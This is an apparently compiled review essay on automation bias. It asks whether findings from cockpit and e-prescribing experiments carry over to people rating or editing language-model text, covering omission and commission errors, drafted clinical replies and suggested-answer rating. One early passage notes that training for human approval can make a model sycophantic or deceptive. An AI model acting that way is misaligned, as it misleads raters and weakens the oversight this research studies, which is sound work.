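# Do the classic moderators of automation bias hold when people evaluate language-model output?

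## What is automation bias, and how is checking a model's text like checking a cockpit display?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's cues instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Psychologists began using the term in the 1990s, as computers took over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection from airline pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that pilots in simulators and students doing simpler tasks treated automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", reading the computer's message without checking the other instruments.

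The same worry now applies to people who check the output of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate prose on request. A rater is anyone who judges, reviews or corrects this output. Developers train models on raters' judgements. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an effective way to teach a model useful behaviour, but warns that optimising too much for human approval can make a model sycophantic or deceptive. It also lists human oversight among the safeguards that developers use once a model is in service. Both training and oversight depend on people noticing when the text is wrong.

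Experimenters spent much of the 1990s and 2000s looking for moderators of automation bias, which are conditions that make it stronger or weaker. They mostly studied accountability (expecting to have to justify one's decisions or results to someone), workload (the demands on a person's attention from competing tasks, difficulty or lack of time), the system's reliability (how often it is right) and training. Whether any of these affects people rating a model's text in the same way depends on how closely that task resembles reading a cockpit display.

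### The errors, and the inattention behind them

A driver who follows the navigation unit and stops reading road signs shows automation bias even when the route is correct, but the bias becomes visible only when the unit fails. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not signal it, as when a writer leaves "form" in place of "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it. A commission error happens when a person follows or accepts something wrong that the system displayed, without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a driver turns down a closed road on the unit's instruction, past the sign that marks the closure.

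The phrase "despite contrary evidence" means that automation bias also includes people who looked at the evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the British Post Office case, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials had substantial evidence of system errors but still preferred the explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

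Complacency, by contrast, is too little monitoring of an automated system that usually works. Kahn and colleagues quote an email by Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had tested the company's Autopilot driving system and grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while busy with calls and email. His complacency was his lack of attention to the driving, and the missed exits were a result of it.

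In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention plays the central part in both complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor machines, and automation bias in people who take advice from them. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever seems to need it least. A system that has worked reliably seems to need very little, especially if other tasks are pressing or the person is disposed to leave machines alone. The person may then stop looking at the raw data, or look without taking it in. If the system misses a problem at that moment, the person misses it too, which is an omission error. If the system gives a wrong instruction, the person follows it, which is a commission error. Because the system is usually right, most lapses do no harm, and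 the person learns to expect none until they notice a failure and start paying attention again.

A rival explanation for commission errors is that people see the contrary evidence but give it less weight because a computer disagrees. To distinguish this from failing to look, Skitka made the automated and non-automated information equally prominent in three of her five studies, which used written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear plant. If people rating a model's text do not look at the evidence, more time and fewer distractions should help them. If they look but discount what they see, putting the source document beside the model's answer will help less than one would hope.

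Some definitions leave out the process altogether. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use the related term "overreliance" to mean adopting an output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. They treat this as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, and note that researchers often describe it as errors of commission. The behaviour is easier to measure than a tendency to substitute cues for evidence, but the definition excludes the driver whose route happened to be right and makes omission errors easy to forget.

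### Three arrangements of person, text and machine

Skitka's first experiment is a simple example of the classic structure. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a map for waypoints, and pressed a button whenever a needle on one of their gauges went into the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could give faulty information or miss events and that every other instrument was always accurate, so these students knew that if the panel and a gauge disagreed, the gauge was right. The experiment therefore included the actual state of the aircraft, an aid that was usually right about it, and a person who could check the aid against independent instruments.

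People meet model text in at least three arrangements, and they differ in how much of this structure survives.

| Arrangement | What the person must get right | The aid | Evidence besides the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rating: a rater marks a model's summary for faults | the quality of the text | none apart from the text | the source article, if the rater has it |
| Advice: a doctor reads a model's suggested diagnosis | the patient's condition | the model's text | examination, test results, records |
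| Suggested rating: a second system proposes a verdict on the text, and the rater confirms or changes it | the quality of the text | the second system | the rater's own reading, and any source |

Advice has the classic structure, with the patient in place of the aircraft and the test results in place of the gauges. Suggested rating has the same structure, but differs in that the rater's own reading, though independent of the second system, depends on the text being judged. A fluent false sentence can therefore mislead both the rater and the second system.

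In plain rating, the text is both what the rater inspects and the source of the cues that might make the rater less careful, and often nothing on the screen does the job of the cockpit's gauges. Skitka could give other students the same events without the aid and see how many they missed. A researcher can do the same with a doctor's advice or a suggested rating, but can't take the text away from someone whose job is to rate it. A study of plain rating can therefore show that people miss faults, but it can't easily show that they do so because a machine wrote the text rather than because they read carelessly. Researchers need another comparison, such as the same text under a different label.

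*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that resembles both checking a cockpit display and checking a model's text. In it, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table with a sentence under it, in the form "the 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand to control where the errors fell. The table corresponds to both the outside world and the cockpit instruments, and the sentence corresponds to the automated aid. If the table were an essay and the figure were a grade, the worker would be checking a suggested rating.

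### What the errors look like in text

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025)

A study of AI-assisted scientific writing applies both errors to generated text. It defines commission as accepting incorrect information that the AI produced, and omission as failing to notice problems that the AI missed. When people rate a model's text, accepting a false statement corresponds to a commission error, because the person goes along with what is on the screen, as with a wrong instruction on a cockpit panel. Failing to notice that the text leaves out something it should include corresponds to an omission error, because nothing in the text marks the gap.

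A model's summary of a patient's hospital stay might give a dose of 50 mg when the chart gives 5 mg. A rater who accepts that dose makes a commission error. The summary might also leave out a penicillin allergy recorded in the chart. A rater who misses that makes an omission error, which is probably more excusable because catching it requires checking the chart with no hint of what to look for.

When a second system suggests a rating, the same fault can be classified differently. Suppose the second system screens the summary and doesn't flag the 50 mg, and the rater approves the summary because there was no flag. The text still contains false content, but the rater has made an omission error with respect to the second system. If the second system instead flags a correct dose as wrong and the rater agrees, the rater has made a commission error and rejected a good text. To label an error as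 omission or commission, one therefore has to specify which machine's cue the person relied on.

A model's text is also harder to check than a cockpit display, where a pilot can see whether a needle is in the red. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, whereas earlier research mostly kept to domains with clear criteria. Whether a summary is missing something depends on what that kind of summary should contain, and two careful raters may disagree.

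### Why accuracy is the wrong number to watch

Beck and colleagues measure two errors separately. Undercorrection is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepted. Overcorrection is rejecting a right output, and its rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejected. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the person handled correctly.

Suppose two raters, Anna and Ben, each check the same ten outputs, four of which are wrong. Anna accepts all six correct outputs and three of the four wrong ones. Ben rejects three of the wrong outputs but also two of the correct ones.

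| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Undercorrection | Overcorrection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Ben | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 25% | 33% | 70% |

Anna and Ben are equally accurate, but Anna's record is what automation bias would produce, and Ben's is closer to the opposite fault, suspicion of machines. Raters may well have that fault too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators favoured versions labelled as human-written even when the label was false.

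The arithmetic behind the table is short:

accuracy = 1 − (share of right outputs × overcorrection rate) − (share of wrong outputs × undercorrection rate)

The better the system, the smaller the share of its outputs that are wrong, and the less undercorrection can lower a rater's overall accuracy. If only four outputs in a hundred are wrong, a rater who accepts everything unread is right 96% of the time.

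In Skitka's simulator, students with the aid handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against about 84 for students without it, but they missed more of the six events that the aid failed to announce. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of the events, so a student who always obeyed it and never checked a gauge would have scored 88. The aided group's average could therefore have come from attentive students or from students who only followed the aid.

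Beck and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. Half of their workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer wrong figures (corrections) and fewer right ones (overcorrections), and their raw accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%. In regression models that adjusted for the workers' age, attitudes and time on task, accuracy did not differ between the groups, but corrections and overcorrections were still lower. Accuracy alone would not have shown that workers with the extra step accepted more wrong figures.

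Undercorrection measures how often people accept errors, but not why. In the same experiment, workers caught 82% of the spelling-type errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Many of the people who missed the second kind presumably checked and could not tell. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues that the term "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support, and so lead to remedies, typically training or new procedures, that do not address all the causes. The best way to separate the aid's effect from the task's difficulty is to include a comparison group that does the same task without the aid. Difficulty affects both groups, so the extra errors in the aided group are the ones the aid has added.

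### When a classic finding carries over

A moderator replicates for model text if a comparable manipulation shifts raters' errors in the same direction as in the classic experiments. A shift in the opposite direction contradicts the classic result, as does a clear lack of any shift in a study large enough to detect one. If nobody has run the manipulation on raters, the moderator is untested.

The test requires effects to match only in direction, because their sizes are not comparable across studies. Skitka planted twelve faults in a hundred events, while Beck and colleagues put four errors among the seven tables they scored. The second aid is far less reliable, and people may well monitor the two differently. "Errors" means omission and commission errors, or undercorrection where a study reports only that, with accuracy as a supplementary measure. Deciding which manipulations are "comparable"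 takes some judgement. Telling raters that they will have to explain their verdicts is close to what the cockpit researchers did when they studied accountability. Beck and colleagues instead offered a bonus to the most accurate raters, which rewards results but does not require raters to explain their verdicts.

A result from a similar task counts as partial support. For example, someone checking a machine's figure against a table verifies a claim against a source, as a rater of text often must, but the claim is a single number that is right or wrong, without paragraphs of confident prose around it.

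## Do people who check model text make both omission and commission errors?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the simulator experiment in 1999, and Skitka gives the fullest account of it in her NASA report. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid failed to react to an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a look at the gauges or the map would have exposed each one.

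The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, against 3% for the unaided students, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59%. The 65% seems to be the commission rate, reported there by mistake.) All but one of the 39 students in that analysis followed at least one wrong instruction, and nine followed all six, so a few careless students can't account for the commission errors. The scoring was, if anything, lenient on omissions, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

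The aided students scored higher overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because they did better on the 88 events for which the aid was right. They responded correctly to 83.03 of those, and the unaided students to 71.85. By subtraction, the aided students responded correctly to 5.64 of the twelve events on which the aid failed, and the unaided students to 11.83. So the aid added about eleven correct responses and took away about six. Commission errors have no true comparison group, because a student without an aid has no instruction to follow, but the unaided students handled nearly all twelve events correctly, so the events weren't hard in themselves.

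On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered these questions after the session, so the answers may only describe how they had behaved. The experiments on accountability are better evidence about causes.

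### Prescribing with alerts that are wrong in both directions

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran a similar test in medicine. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case had a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, and one item on each list was dangerous for that patient, for instance because of its dose or an interaction with another drug. The system had no alerts in three cases, flagged the dangerous item in another three, and in the last three missed the dangerous item and flagged a safe medicine instead.

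A student who let the dangerous item through made an omission error, and one who withheld the safe medicine after a false alert made a commission error. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference linked from each alert.

The cases also varied in difficulty. Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of information to consider, and complex cases had eight medicines and seventeen pieces of information. In some of the simple cases, the system interrupted the student with a dose calculation.

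| Cases | Dangerous item missed: no alerts | Missed: correct alerts | Missed: wrong alerts | Safe medicine withheld: no alerts | Withheld: wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts increased both kinds of error at every level, and neither complexity nor interruption changed the size of the increase much. Across all cases, students missed 49% of dangerous items without alerts and 78% with wrong alerts. They withheld 7% of safe medicines without alerts and 64% with wrong ones. Correct alerts cut the misses to 8%, so the aid helped a lot when it worked, as Skitka's did.

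Skitka's unaided students missed almost nothing, while Lyell's missed half of the dangerous items. The alerts therefore accounted for 29 percentage points of the 78% miss rate in Lyell's experiment, and the rest came from the ordinary difficulty of spotting a bad prescription. Without the unaided group, a reader might have blamed the alerts for all of it. Nearly all published work on model text lacks this comparison with unaided people.

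The missing alert and the false alert always occurred in the same case, which also affects the omission figure. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have felt that the checking was done, so some of the extra misses could come from the false alert rather than the missing one. The combined effect is still the useful one to know, because an automatic checker used to help rate a model's text will often make both kinds of error together. The students were also novices, and no real patient depended on them.

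### Doctors editing drafted replies

Neither experiment involved checking prose. Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) came closer by having doctors edit replies to patients' messages. Many American patients now write to their doctors through a hospital's website, and some hospitals have a language model draft the reply for the doctor to edit and send. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro's team asked 20 practising primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit 18 drafted replies each, four of which contained significant errors.

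One faulty draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four errors, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least a fifth of the physicians must therefore have edited a faulty draft and still left the error in it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, another summary of the same paper, reports that the average physician missed the error in 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and that only one of the 20 addressed all four errors.

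People who check model text make both errors. Passing the outdated vaccine advice is a commission error, and passing the reply that doesn't mention a possible clot is an omission error. Passing the draft about the sick child is arguably both, because the draft leaves out the emergency and offers a wrong explanation instead.

It is harder to say how many of these errors the drafts caused, because in the design that PcMED Project summarises, no physician answered the same 18 messages without drafts. Some of the 20 might have missed the ketoacidosis from the patient's message alone, as Lyell's students missed dangerous prescriptions. It seems less likely that they would have made the typing error when writing their own replies. The two-thirds is therefore a miss rate for checking drafts and an upper bound on what automation bias contributed.

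The physicians didn't feel they were missing errors. In a survey after the exercise, 90% rated the drafts trustworthy, 75% rated them safe to use, and 19 of the 20 found them helpful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance, which is how Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency.

In live use, clinicians can ignore a draft that seems odd and write their own reply, which may filter out some bad drafts. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, collected 23 studies of drafted replies to patients. In those that tracked real inboxes, clinicians used 12% of the drafts at one health system, 20% at another, and 17.5% rising to 36% at a third. But the studies mostly measured how good or empathetic the drafts were, how often staff used them and how long replying took. Those outcomes can't show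 whether the drafts that doctors chose to send still had errors in them. Such errors could be serious, since one team in the review judged that about 7% of a model's unedited replies to cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death.

### A splint that nobody applied

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, studied physicians editing drafts that contained a model's own errors rather than planted ones. At a hospital in Seoul, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they did the same cases in a different order by editing drafts from a language model that the researchers had trained on the hospital's records. The researchers then audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one confabulation, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had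 applied.

Five of the six physicians deleted the splint and the dressing, and the least experienced one left them in. This catch rate is much better than in Biro's exercise, but it is based on a single false passage, and the conditions favoured the reviewers. Each physician had already written a note on the same patient from the same record earlier that day, so their memory of the case was fairly fresh when they read about the invented procedure.

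For the six omissions, the team ran a different check. They looked at the notes the physicians had written by hand, not at whether the physicians had put the missing items back into the drafts. Of the 36 handwritten notes, 21 left out the same item as the draft, and Song and colleagues infer that the items were of low importance. That may be right, but the other 15 notes included the item, and the published audit doesn't establish whether those physicians restored it when they edited the draft. If they didn't, that would be an omission error, since they had thought the fact worth recording about an hour before.

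The notes' quality scores give an indirect hint that editors miss omissions. Three other emergency physicians, who didn't know which note was which, scored every note from 1 to 5. The raw drafts scored 4.34 for completeness and the edited versions 4.23. Correctness also fell, from 4.45 to 4.38, while conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23. On balance, then, the editors cut more than they restored. The differences are small and the scorers agreed only moderately, but the direction fits people who treat a draft as something to trim. The median time for a note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with the draft, which leaves little time to check the record for what is missing.

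Facts that human writers often omit aren't necessarily trivial. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared clinicians' reference notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. All 98 notes they audited had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies, and the team graded a third of all the discrepancies as critical. They concede that a good short note can leave out much of what a patient said, and their standard is stricter than a working doctor's. Still, a reviewer who would have left a fact out of her own note is less likely to notice that the model did too, and if she misses it, her omission error has little to do with the machine.

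### What reviewers' own reports can count

Hospitals have mostly gathered evidence by asking reviewers what was wrong with the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports such a review of an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. Thirty-one physicians at the University of California, Davis used it for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes, hallucinations (things nobody had said) in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" (real remarks that the scribe misattributed or should have left out) in 9.3%.

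Omissions were the most reported error partly because the questionnaire splits false content into two categories, hallucinations and accidental inclusions. Together, those categories had 74 reports, compared with 64 for omissions, though some notes may appear in both counts. Only seven omissions and nine hallucinations reached the top two grades of severity.

The 18% in the Davis survey includes only omissions that physicians noticed. To report one, a physician had to recall, typically about four hours after the visit, something that the draft gave her no reason to think of. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a physician's own perspective and the passage of time may have biased the ratings. The number of omissions that physicians missed could be small or several times the number they reported.

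The editing records don't supply the missing information. In the 960 notes for which the vendor had editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unchanged. An unchanged note may have needed no edits, since two-thirds of the rated notes raised no concern, and an edited note can still contain the original error, as Biro's study showed. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which probably reflects their writing preferences as much as how carefully they checked.

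In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least weekly. These users estimated that they verified 70.3% of outputs line by line, and 36 of them (64.3%) had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. Users who trusted the output more said they checked less of it (rank correlation −0.31).

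Even if those estimates are accurate, the remaining 30% of outputs went into the record with less than a full check, and the survey could not capture any faults left in them. Reports of this kind can even make a tool look safer when its users check less. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 drafts, ten of them faulty, and each finds every fault in the drafts she checks. If one checks 90 drafts and the other 30, the first will report about nine errors and the second about three. The Romanian questionnaire also put wrong doses, invented findings and missing diagnoses under one definition of error, so it can't separate missing from false content.

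Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of scribe notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In the Davis survey, omissions made up 45% of reported problems (64 of 142). This gap would be expected if physicians overlooked omissions more readily than false statements. The evidence is weak, though, because the audits covered other products and because Taylor and colleagues counted notes with an omission rather than individual omissions, which lowers the share whenever a note has several.

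### Does missing content escape more often than false content?

People who check model text can be expected to make omission errors, because nothing on the page marks a gap. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that a link to the source document helps a doctor check a claim but can't help her find a claim that the model never made. She would have to read the patient's whole record to be sure of finding every omission, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. According to the paper, there is no known large-scale study of the effects of these omissions.

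Experiments with language models as reviewers strongly support the argument. Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one fact and asked models to judge each note against the transcript. The flawed note either lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. They measured how reliably a judge scored the flawed note lower, with 0.5 equal to chance. Across eight judge designs, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports the same imbalance outside medicine. When models had to repair a flawed answer key, a mid-sized model caught 86% of the wrong entries but restored 15% of the deleted ones. A larger model restored 37.5%, mainly by proposing far more additions, many of them wrong.

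The classic experiments give some reason to think people may differ from models here. In both, the aid's false statements did more damage than its missing alerts. Skitka's aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events but followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Lyell's students made more omission errors (missing dangerous items) than commission errors (withholding safe ones), but they missed half of the dangerous items even without help. Wrong alerts raised omission errors by 29 percentage points and commission errors by 57. If people check model text the way they monitor a cockpit panel, false content would be a bigger danger than missing content.

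However, the panel is a poor guide on this point. When Skitka's aid failed to announce an event, the gauges or the map still showed it on the same screen, but readers of a summary seldom have such a cue to what it left out.

Biro's exercise is the only test with people that bears directly on this question, because it planted both kinds of fault. Fox and colleagues take its results to show that physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and they conclude that blindness to omissions is specific to machine judges. The published figures are consistent with that. If at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the fault in each draft, and the average miss rate was 66.6%, the miss rates for the four drafts can't have differed much. Medical Economics reports that five of the 20 flagged the child's ketoacidosis, so 15 missed it, which is about the most the figures allow and slightly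 more than the average implies.

But the exercise had 20 physicians, two drafts with false content and two with missing content, so there were about 40 judgements of each kind. With two-thirds of them misses, the exercise could easily have failed to detect a true gap of around twenty percentage points in either direction. The drafts also differed in more than the kind of fault. Noticing a misspelt medicine takes different knowledge from recognising an emergency in a child, and a physician who let the misspelling pass may have thought it harmless. The equal miss rates therefore don't tell us much about whether missing content is harder to catch than false content.

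Some false statements are much easier to catch than others. In the companion census to their benchmark, Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial scribes had written up a physical examination after telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A doctor who remembers the call has what she needs to spot that error, as Song's physicians did with the splint. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a harder case, an AI summary that changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". Both words are plausible, so a reader would find the error only by checking the record, as she would for an omission. The ten physicians in that evaluation, who gave 147 sets of comments, complained of missing or confusing information more often than of hallucinations.

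Other studies mix the two kinds of fault. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues inserted errors into 200 radiology reports. The errors included omissions, unwanted insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. In the review's summary, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. Those rates are far above the one-third in Biro's exercise, perhaps because finding errors was the whole task. However, the review gives no figures by type of error and doesn't describe the reports as machine-written.

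In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study outside medicine, ten researchers assessed long answers from a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All ten complained of some kind of incompleteness before the study team had suggested any categories of error. One answer about the limitations of a method discussed its computing cost but left out the paper's central point, that the number of combinations to handle grows exponentially. Readers who already know what an answer should contain can therefore notice missing content. The study team hadn't planted the omissions, though, so the number the experts missed is unknown.

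Many rating tasks don't cover missing content. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers checked short highlights against the descriptions that the highlights summarised and marked the passages that were wrong. The team sorted the errors into incorrect, misleading and impossible to check. These categories apply only to passages that are present, so a highlight that left out the most important fact in the description would have had no error marked. The workers' main failing was overcorrection, which means marking correct passages as errors. The researchers suspect this happened when workers couldn't quickly find a fact in a long source text, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. Raters who miss a fact that is in the source presumably can't tell when a summary leaves one out.

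No known study larger than Biro's, which used four drafts, plants both omissions and false statements in summaries or long answers and counts how many of each people miss. Fox and colleagues have released a benchmark that could supply the materials, with 293 omission pairs in its evaluation set and 202 pairs in which a fact is added or altered. They also graded the omissions by severity. In the published study, one physician validated 70 items as a check on the benchmark. Giving the notes to physicians who don't know which are flawed, with and without the transcript, would measure the two miss rates directly. Comparing the rates would need some care, because the benchmark's false facts and most of its omissions come from separate rounds of construction. A cleaner test would delete a fact in one version of a note and change the same fact in another.

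If the two miss rates turn out equal, omissions would still be the larger problem in practice, because models commit more of them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from model-written notes. They found that 1.47% were hallucinated, while the omission rate was 3.45%. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* lists what scribes most often leave out, which is the patient's social circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms that the patient reported, and advises doctors to look for those in particular. This gives reviewers a short list to check against, which partly makes up for the lack of a cue in the text.

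A machine can also draw up the list. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a detector trained on summaries written before language models were in wide use. It learns which sentences in a patient's notes doctors tend to keep, then shows the reviewer any such sentence that the new summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians looked at its suggestions for 25 hospital admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. The evaluation didn't measure how many of these omissions the clinicians would have found by themselves.

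A detector of this kind is an aid in the classic sense, and a reviewer can take the absence of a flag to mean that nothing is missing. Fox and colleagues improved their two detectors by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The better detector still flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had an omission, so a physician who assumed that unflagged notes were complete would wrongly accept most of the incomplete ones. Lyell's students, who had a similar warning to double-check, missed 78% of the dangerous items when the alerts failed.

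## What happens when raters are shown an AI's suggested answer?

Besides warning flags, a machine can give a rater a complete answer, shown next to the document that would confirm or refute it. Firms that prepare data for machine learning often do this through pre-annotation, in which a model labels thousands of documents and people then review and correct the labels.

Rating with an AI's suggested answer is the closest that work with model output comes to Skitka's simulator, with the document in place of the gauges and the suggestion in place of the panel. A researcher who knows the right answers can decide which suggestions will be wrong. But a panel can give no alert during an event, whereas a suggested answer is always on the screen, so these experiments measure commission errors and reveal little about omission errors.

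### Checking a figure against a table

In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, each worker checked ten tables. Everyone saw the same three tables first, but the suggested figures in them were all right for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. The seven scored tables followed in random order, four of them with wrong figures.

The researchers crossed this manipulation with two others, the requirement to type in the right figure after a rejection and the bonus for accuracy, which made eight groups. The bonus gave the most accurate tenth of workers £0.75 on top of their £1.95 fee. To test whether attitudes mattered, the researchers had surveyed people about AI and automation a week earlier, and 1,230 of the 2,784 workers came from that survey.

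| Factor | Effect on the seven scored tables |
|---|---|
| Having to type the right figure after rejecting one | Fewer rejections of wrong figures and of right ones; accuracy 68% against 66%, with no difference in the regression |
| Three wrong suggestions at the start instead of three right ones | No meaningful difference |
| Bonus for the most accurate tenth | No meaningful difference |
| Favourable attitude to AI (measured, not assigned) | More wrong figures accepted, lower accuracy |

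Beck and colleagues warn in their abstract that the typing step "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". The version published in *Harvard Data Science Review* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) also emphasizes accepted errors. The warning is fair, but accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher with the typing step. The difference was two percentage points, or about one extra correct decision for every seven workers, each judging seven tables. The step made workers more reluctant to reject anything, and on these tables it prevented slightly more false rejections than it added accepted errors.

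One table helps to explain this. Its suggested figure for the company BlackBerry was right, but workers had to know that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see that. Only 21% accepted the figure. Anything that discourages rejection will raise accuracy on a table like that, even if workers understand it no better. If workers could have confirmed every right figure by matching numbers, the typing step would probably have looked worse.

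Workers caught 82% of the spelling-type errors the researchers planted, about 77% of the errors in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or emissions category, and 31% of the errors that broke the reporting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Haste doesn't seem to explain much of why workers missed errors. They spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong suggestion and 55 seconds on screens with a right one, and 55 seconds whether or not they judged the figure correctly. In the regression, workers who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors but also rejected more right figures.

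The null result for early errors is surprising if one expects people to lose trust in an AI that starts badly. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure independently. The three wrong figures may also have had little effect because they could only reduce trust among workers who noticed the errors, and many workers probably missed at least one. The bonus was small, with an expected value of about seven pence for a worker with an average chance of winning it. The experiment therefore shows that this bonus didn't help, but not that incentives in general don't.

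Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the right ones, and they were more accurate overall. Their advantage was partly due to the mix of tables, since four of the seven suggestions were wrong. A worker who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, and one who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%. If the AI's suggestions had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics' extra false rejections would have lowered their accuracy much more.

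Beck and colleagues list as a limitation that no group did the task without suggestions. Workers who found the figures themselves might have broken the reporting rules just as often. The experiment shows how the conditions of checking change what people accept, but not how many of the accepted errors the suggestions caused. The task also involved checking numbers rather than prose.

### A wrong grade beside the marked answers

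Workers who miss a broken rule may not know the rule. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ruled out that explanation. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so any teacher could work out the fair grade by counting.

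For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. For the others, one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told either that the 5 came from a colleague or that it came from an algorithm. Each teacher gave one grade, and the outcome was its distance from the fair grade, which was three points for a teacher who kept the 5.

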